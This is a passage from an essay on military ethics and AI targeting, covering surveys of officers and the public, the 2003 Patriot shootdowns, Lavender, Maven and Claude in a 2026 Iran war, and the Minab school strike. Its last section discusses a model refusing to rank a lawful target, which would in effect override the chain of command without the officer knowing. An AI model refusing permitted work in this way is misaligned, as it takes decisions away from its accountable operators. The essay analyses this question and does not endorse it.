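These officers took some responsibility for judging the ends of war, which the traditional division leaves to politicians. More of them would resign over killing families than over an unnecessary war, but they responded in almost the same way to the war and the interrogations. The question described the war's aims as unachievable, so some officers may have objected because they expected it to fail rather than because they thought it unjust.

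Only about 15% of officers were inclined to disobey openly and then either resign publicly or wait to be dismissed, while 66% would go around the chain of command to influence the decision. About 35% supported "slow-rolling", which means carrying out an order as slowly as possible. A general who does this may prevent some harm but also leaves his subordinates unsure whose decision they are carrying out.

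Only 18.4% of the students at the three participating colleges responded, and officers who care about dissent may have been more likely to do so. The survey's author also concedes to critics that no senior officer resigned publicly in protest during Trump's first term, although two reportedly considered it.

### Judging soldiers by their side's cause

If combatants are morally equal, soldiers who do the same thing deserve the same judgement. Sagan and Valentino (2019), in *Just War and Unjust Soldiers*, tested whether Americans agree. According to Stanford News' *In a war perceived as just, many Americans excuse soldiers* (2019), each of 750 adults read one of five invented news stories in which soldiers from Eastland attacked a base in Westria and killed 500 enemy soldiers. The stories differed in three ways:

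- Eastland had either invaded without provocation or counterattacked after Westria invaded.
- Its soldiers were volunteers, except in one story about an unprovoked invasion by unwilling conscripts.
- In two of the stories about volunteers, one for each kind of war, the soldiers also executed unarmed civilians, mostly the wives and children of Westrian soldiers.

In the stories without a massacre, 62.8% of readers said that volunteers in the counterattack had acted ethically, compared with 22% for volunteers in the invasion. In the invasion story, 56.9% supported imprisoning the soldiers just for taking part, and 40.6% supported executing them for it. If the groups were equal, about 150 people read each story, so chance could easily shift any of these figures by 8 percentage points, but it could hardly explain the 41-point gap in how ethical the volunteers were judged to be.

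Like McMahan, these Americans judged soldiers partly by their cause. But McMahan opposes punishing soldiers merely for taking part in a war, and no philosopher in this debate would excuse the massacre, as many respondents did. Sagan and Valentino report that half were willing to let it go unpunished when the soldiers were fighting for a just cause. In that scenario, 43% wanted no punishment of any kind, compared with 18.5% when the soldiers were invaders.

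Sagan calls this moral licensing in a 2020 interview with the Carnegie Council. People who think someone is righteous judge his later behaviour more kindly, as they may with the police. He and Valentino fear that writing McMahan's principles into the law of war would encourage this habit. McMahan could accept this worry without changing his mind about what soldiers may do, because it concerns how people would use the principles. Rodin would give the just side no extra permissions, but the survey suggests many people would grant them anyway.

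McMahan (2019), in *Extremism and Confusion in American Views about the Ethics of War*, objects that asking whether soldiers "acted ethically" does not show whether people blame them, because someone may think a conscript did wrong but has an excuse. Support for executing the invaders fell to 21.8% when they were unwilling conscripts, about half the figure for volunteers, so many respondents probably made some allowance for duress.

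He also doubts that the respondents had a coherent view. About one in eight thought Eastland's unprovoked invasion was justified. In a later survey by Sagan and Valentino, almost three quarters agreed that ethics "just don't apply" in war, although people who believed this should not have been able to say whether any soldier acted ethically.

More than two thirds of respondents rejected the claim that the invaders were justified in killing Westrian troops who would otherwise have killed them. This result bears on Lichtenberg's defence of soldiers who only want to stay alive, but these invaders were storming a base, and the survey had no question about a soldier caught in an ambush.

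Walzer argues in *On Reciprocity and Practical Morality* (2019) that people might have answered differently if the questions had invited them to think about reciprocity. Researchers could, for example, first ask respondents how they would want an enemy to treat their own country's soldiers. Sagan agrees that this would probably change some answers, but points out that reminding people of enemy atrocities would push them the other way. In the abstract of *The Condemnation-Absolution Syndrome* (2019), the political scientist Robert Keohane recommends replicating the survey before drawing broad conclusions.

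In a separate set of studies from the same year, Watkins and Goodwin (2019) found much the same asymmetry. For *A fundamental asymmetry in judgments of soldiers at war*, they asked Americans online about many acts, such as shooting an enemy soldier who was running away. They describe the results in Just Security's *Do Moral Judgments of War Support the Principle of Combatant Equality?*. More than half the participants accepted the moral equality of combatants when the researchers explained it to them. But in concrete cases, participants judged most acts more harshly if the soldier was on the unjust side. The exceptions were very bad acts, such as defiling corpses, and very good ones, such as protecting enemy civilians.

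When Watkins and Goodwin told participants in one study that a superior had ordered the act, they judged the soldier no differently from one who had acted on his own initiative. Walzer argues that soldiers on both sides deserve the same judgement because of their "shared servitude", but reminding participants of this servitude did not make their judgements of the two sides more equal.

The soldier's own opinion of the war mattered more. The gap between the two sides shrank when participants read that the soldiers had decided their country was wrong to fight, protested, and then served competently as conscripts. Vitoria would have found this odd, since such a soldier fights against his conscience and cannot plead that he trusted his government. Participants may have made allowances for conscription, or they may have thought less of a soldier on the just side who did not believe in his cause.

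These findings don't settle whether Walzer or McMahan is right. If popularity were evidence for McMahan's view, it would also be evidence for overlooking massacres by the just side. In *Judgments of Morality in War*, Frankfurt and Coady (2021) are sceptical of Watkins's later suggestion that ordinary people's judgements could help determine how to hold people accountable for their actions in war. Public opinion can still affect who escapes punishment. Sagan and Valentino found that 41% of Americans, but only 12% of Democrats, supported President Trump's pardons of convicted war criminals.

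### Blaming a pilot or a machine for the same strike

People may judge a decision differently when a machine makes it instead of a soldier. In the early study *AI in the Sky* (2017), Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz asked 720 people online about a story based on the film *Eye in the Sky*. In the story, military and legal commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists who are preparing a suicide bombing, but a child is in the blast zone. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launches or cancels the strike.

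| Who decided | Said cancelling was wrong | Said launching was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human pilot | 26% | 15% |
| Drone or AI | 20% | 28% |

Ratings of blame followed the same pattern. In two further studies, 80% to 83% of participants thought that the strike should be launched, whether the decision fell to a person or a machine, so they did not expect different decisions from the two. Malle and colleagues suggest instead that people see the pilot as part of the chain of command, so his superiors' approval helps to justify launching the strike and makes it harder to justify cancelling it.

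They tested this explanation with a version in which the pilot checked with his commanders, who gave him full authority to decide. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants had blamed the ordinary pilot over 20 points more for cancelling than for launching. For the pilot with full authority, the difference was only 8.5 points. The change was not quite statistically reliable, but it suggests that if an army wants the lieutenant to veto bad recommendations, her superiors should tell her beforehand that the decision is hers. Otherwise, people may blame her for using her veto.

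The same team found the difference between humans and machines in a second study, which asked 549 people about an AI. The difference was not reliable in a third study, which called the drone "autonomous" only once. The first study also excluded the 29% of participants who read about the AI, and the 51% who read about the drone, who denied that the machine could be a moral agent. Its results therefore describe only people willing to blame a machine. Since most participants wanted the strike to go ahead, their judgments might have been different if the pilot had cancelled an obviously reckless strike.

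Watkins and Goodwin's participants, by contrast, gave soldiers no extra credit for obeying orders. The two results are compatible if people take obedience for granted but still notice when a soldier goes against a decision that superiors have approved. Neither team tested cases where participants don't know whether the superiors had the right to approve the decision.

### Officers' and cadets' trust in AI

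Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has studied what makes officers willing to use AI in war. He asked them how much they would trust imaginary systems whose features varied at random, which let him estimate the effect of each feature. He defines trust as deciding to use a technology because one expects it to work reliably. An officer can trust a targeting system in this sense and still consider herself fully responsible for the attack.

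Lushenko's *Trust but verify* (2024) reported that officers generally doubted the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a major rival. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, nearly 100 officers each rated nine scenarios, which produced over 800 ratings. This is enough to compare features of the scenarios, but the ratings came from a small group that did not represent the US military as a whole.

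Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used an October 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges to study strategic decisions. The officers trusted AI more when it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, left people some control and was subject to international oversight. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission, which Lushenko takes as evidence against the claim that service members defer uncritically to machines. But officers may reason carefully about an imaginary system in a questionnaire and still follow bad advice when rushed, as some of the Belgian cadets and officers did when they played drone operators.

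A newer study at West Point, the US Army's academy, came closer to testing behaviour. In it, 236 cadets and a comparable sample of the public did a target identification task with AI advice. Defense One (2026) reported that the cadets scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI and were less than half as likely to trust the chatbot when it was wrong. Defense One suggests that efforts such as West Point's 2024–25 academic theme on people and machines worked. That may be right, but West Point also selects its students, so a fairer test would compare cadets who had taken the relevant courses with cadets who had not.

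## What the use of AI targeting systems in war shows

Armies have used software to identify targets in war for more than 20 years, and inquiries and journalists have revealed a good deal about the people who operated it. These operators often saw only a symbol on a radar screen, a name on a list or a set of coordinates.

### Patriot crews in 2003

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. The version used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, so it was not AI in the current sense, but its operators faced a similar problem. The software classified each object on the radar, and a crew could approve each shot or set the system to fire automatically.

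Early on 23 March, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The software had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars, so the battery's crew thought it was heading for them. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through another battery. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but had learned little about recognising false alarms.

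Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). A false track on the screen looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, although on Scharre's account nobody had given an order to fire. The order's wording and source were both clear, but its effect depended on a setting that the people involved had overlooked.

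The crew that shot down the Tornado may have deferred to the machine, but a crew determined to judge for itself would have had only the same symbol to go on and the same minute to decide. According to the inquiry, the software would probably have reclassified the plane if the crew had waited. But waiting would have seemed reckless to people who believed a missile was about to hit them.

### Lavender

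In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on a system called Lavender, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled those of known militants, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspects. The army approved its use after checking a sample of several hundred and finding it right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

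One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, one person working eight hours a day could have approved the whole list in 26 days. The more serious problem is that this check would probably have missed most of the errors the officers described. They said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, and people who had a militant's name or old phone, and most of these people were presumably men.

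The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law. Both accounts of the checks could be true, because the army described its rules and the officers described their practice, but the accounts of what the software did are harder to reconcile. Nobody outside the army has been able to examine its records, and the 20-second figure comes from people whose names and units were not published.

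### The first day of the Iran war

American forces relied far more openly on AI in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, classifies targets, and recommends weapons. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, ranked the targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

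The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 in the first week, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), told the Senate in *Disruption, Change, and Opportunity in the Central Region* (2026) that the official total for 38 days of major combat was more than 13,500 strikes.

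On the first day, this came to about one target every 86 seconds. Many people worked at once and had prepared much of the list beforehand, so each person could have had longer than that to check a target. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, provides better evidence. In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how they fitted an operation's objectives. People involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry said that Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes.

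DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) quotes Cooper as saying in a March video that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". There is no good reason to doubt this, but a person makes the final decision whether she studies a target for a day or approves it after a glance, so we cannot tell from his statement how much anyone checked.

### The school at Minab

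That same day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the American targeting database still listed it as a military site.

Anyone who looked at recent pictures could have seen the mistake. By 2017 walls separated the school from the base, and the two had different entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows bright paint and a football pitch. The school also had a website. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes to the site, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

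Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence that its software was to blame. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. The staff may have sincerely believed that something was checking the data, but nobody had taken on that task.

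In Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials instead blamed the analysts who had compiled the target list over many years and missed the changes. Reviewers normally recheck targets in the last day or two before a strike, and they can ask for software to compare old and new images if something seems odd. It is not known whether anyone asked for this at Minab. Albergotti argues that AI might well have prevented the disaster, since even an internet search could have turned up the school.

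These explanations are compatible. People put the wrong label in the database, other people trusted Maven to catch such errors, and nobody seems to have used the software that could have caught this one. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The check is useful, but it will also give staff a better reason to rely on Maven, so they will need to know which errors it still misses.

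### Who approved what

President Trump ordered the war, and Centcom carried out the strike. Between the order and the strike, the target passed through what the military calls the kill chain, which traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Maven is used between the first intelligence and the later reviews. The officials who described the inquiry did not publicly identify the person who confirmed that the school was a military site, or explain what that person saw.

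Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and none of their remaining members reviewed Minab. Such a review was routine, though not compulsory. It might not have caught the error, but Hannah Allam reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026) that officials told her the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year. Current and former personnel also told her that the administration had lowered the level of authorization required for lethal force, although this does not show who approved the strike on Minab.

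In May, Senator Mark Kelly, whom the Pentagon had tried to punish for his video about illegal orders, asked Cooper about Centcom's own team, which had shrunk from ten people to one. *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Central Command* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, records Cooper's reply that avoiding civilian casualties was now part of the command's culture, that "dozens, if not hundreds, of people" took part in the process, and that the nine who had left the team still worked on the problem in other posts. This is not very reassuring, because a hundred people can make the same mistake as the two brigades at Abu Ghraib if each assumes that someone else has checked whether the building is a school.

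The Miami Herald (2026) reported that Cooper also testified that Minab was the only incident of civilian casualties he knew of in more than 13,600 strikes. That count is not a reliable error rate, because a command with fewer people looking for civilian casualties will probably find fewer of them. United Nations investigators attributed a second deadly strike on the same day, on a sports centre in Lamerd, to American forces, but Centcom denies responsibility.

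The same investigators reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider both strikes war crimes. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, they found that the United States did not properly verify intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the Minab site, and that it acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

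The Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026) reported that Cooper told members of Congress the school was on an active cruise missile base. But the UN experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and they found no evidence of military use there. If they are right, the school's location does not explain why anyone aimed at it, though it could have explained a missile that missed its target or a blast that spread too far.

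"Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court requires, and the finding concerns the United States rather than any named person. The launch crew probably have the strongest excuse. They presumably received coordinates, and an order to fire at coordinates is not manifestly unlawful. Unlike the lieutenant, they could not watch the street and see children go in. An analyst who could have checked a recent image has a weaker excuse, unless superiors left him no time to do so. The commanders who set the pace and decided not to involve the civilian-harm staff knew, or should have known, that errors would become harder to catch.

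The Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike might answer some of these questions. Officials said it had been nearly complete for months. But in October, Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of its completion.

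### Did the operators defer?

The evidence on Minab shows that Centcom's staff used Maven, that the software shortened their work, and that this process produced the school as a recommended target for the first day. Officials involved in the inquiry also say that staff relied too much on the software. It is only an inference that a particular officer had doubts about the school, or would have had them, and deferred to the software.

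Perhaps nobody who reviewed Minab opened any other evidence. That would still be a failure, but not one of automation bias. Training in how to disagree helps officers who defer too readily, but these officers would have needed a current photograph and time to look at it.

A similar disaster happened long before Maven, in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that his agency had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had located it wrongly, and that databases of protected buildings did not show the embassy's new address. An intelligence officer had raised doubts before the attack, but they did not stop it. Bad data and lost warnings can therefore lead to such a strike without AI. Software could still make these errors more common by letting an army attack more targets before anyone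 has checked the data. According to Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), commanders are mainly using these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible.

To test whether officers defer to Maven's recommendations, investigators would need its logs. These might show how long reviewers spent on each target, which images they opened and how often they rejected a recommendation. A low rejection rate alone would prove little, since the recommendations could be good or nobody could be reading them. Investigators would learn more by adding some known errors to the list, as airport security services do with pictures of weapons, and counting how many the reviewers caught.

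There is also little evidence that AI makes strikes safer. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. That harm increased, though the increase could have other causes, such as looser rules on whom to attack. According to Military Times, Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time. This inaccuracy matters for moving vehicles, but it did not cause the error at Minab, where the site was already on a list.

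### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for talks in Geneva, the US government said that the appropriate level could vary with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment did not have to mean manual control.

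A fixed rule would be hard to write because a minute may be plenty of time to recognise an incoming missile but far too little to find out who is in a building. But such a flexible standard does little to help an operator decide whether she has done enough. The directive is more specific about design. It requires that trained operators be able to understand the controls and see the system's state, and that there be clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Nathan White might have lived if the people around that Patriot battery had understood it was in automatic mode.

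The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some defensive systems that people supervise, such as those that protect bases against sudden missile attacks. It covers weapons, not planning software as such. A Tomahawk aimed at a place that a person has approved raises no difficulty under the directive, even if they approved it because software recommended it. The directive therefore would not have required anyone to examine Minab more closely.

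On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva decided to begin drafting international rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not settled whether it will be binding. The United States had wanted a slower process leading to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also opposed binding rules. Even a strict treaty might not apply to a case like Minab unless it covers decision-support software.

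### The developer behind the software

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has raised another doubt about who is in command. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reports that the Trump administration announced a ban on Anthropic's products in government systems hours before the first strikes on Iran. The military had six months to phase them out and went on using Claude in the meantime. Officers relied on it so heavily that the administration would have used its legal powers to keep it if Anthropic had told them to stop.

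The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

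The government's worry is reasonable. A developer's training affects what a model recommends and what it refuses to do. If Claude declined to rank a lawful target during a battle, an unelected company outside the chain of command would in effect have made the decision. An officer might not even realise that a decision had been made. If a building were missing from her list, she could not tell whether the intelligence was weak, the army had set a filter or the developer had trained the model to avoid such targets.

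But this argument applies to every developer. When Palantir added its new check after Minab, it changed which targets officers would see flagged, and a company that replaced Anthropic would also train its own model. The government could answer that a supplier that has openly objected to some military uses is more likely to interfere with them. But a commander can plan around a limit more easily when the supplier has declared it in advance. The court's ruling also concerned a risk, and Anthropic's power to influence a model is not evidence that it had misused that power.

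Developers have some control over what targeting software does but no authority over a soldier, so a model's refusal is no more an order to her than its recommendation is. Both may still be evidence about the target, and she can weigh that evidence better if her army tells her what limits the model has and who chose them.
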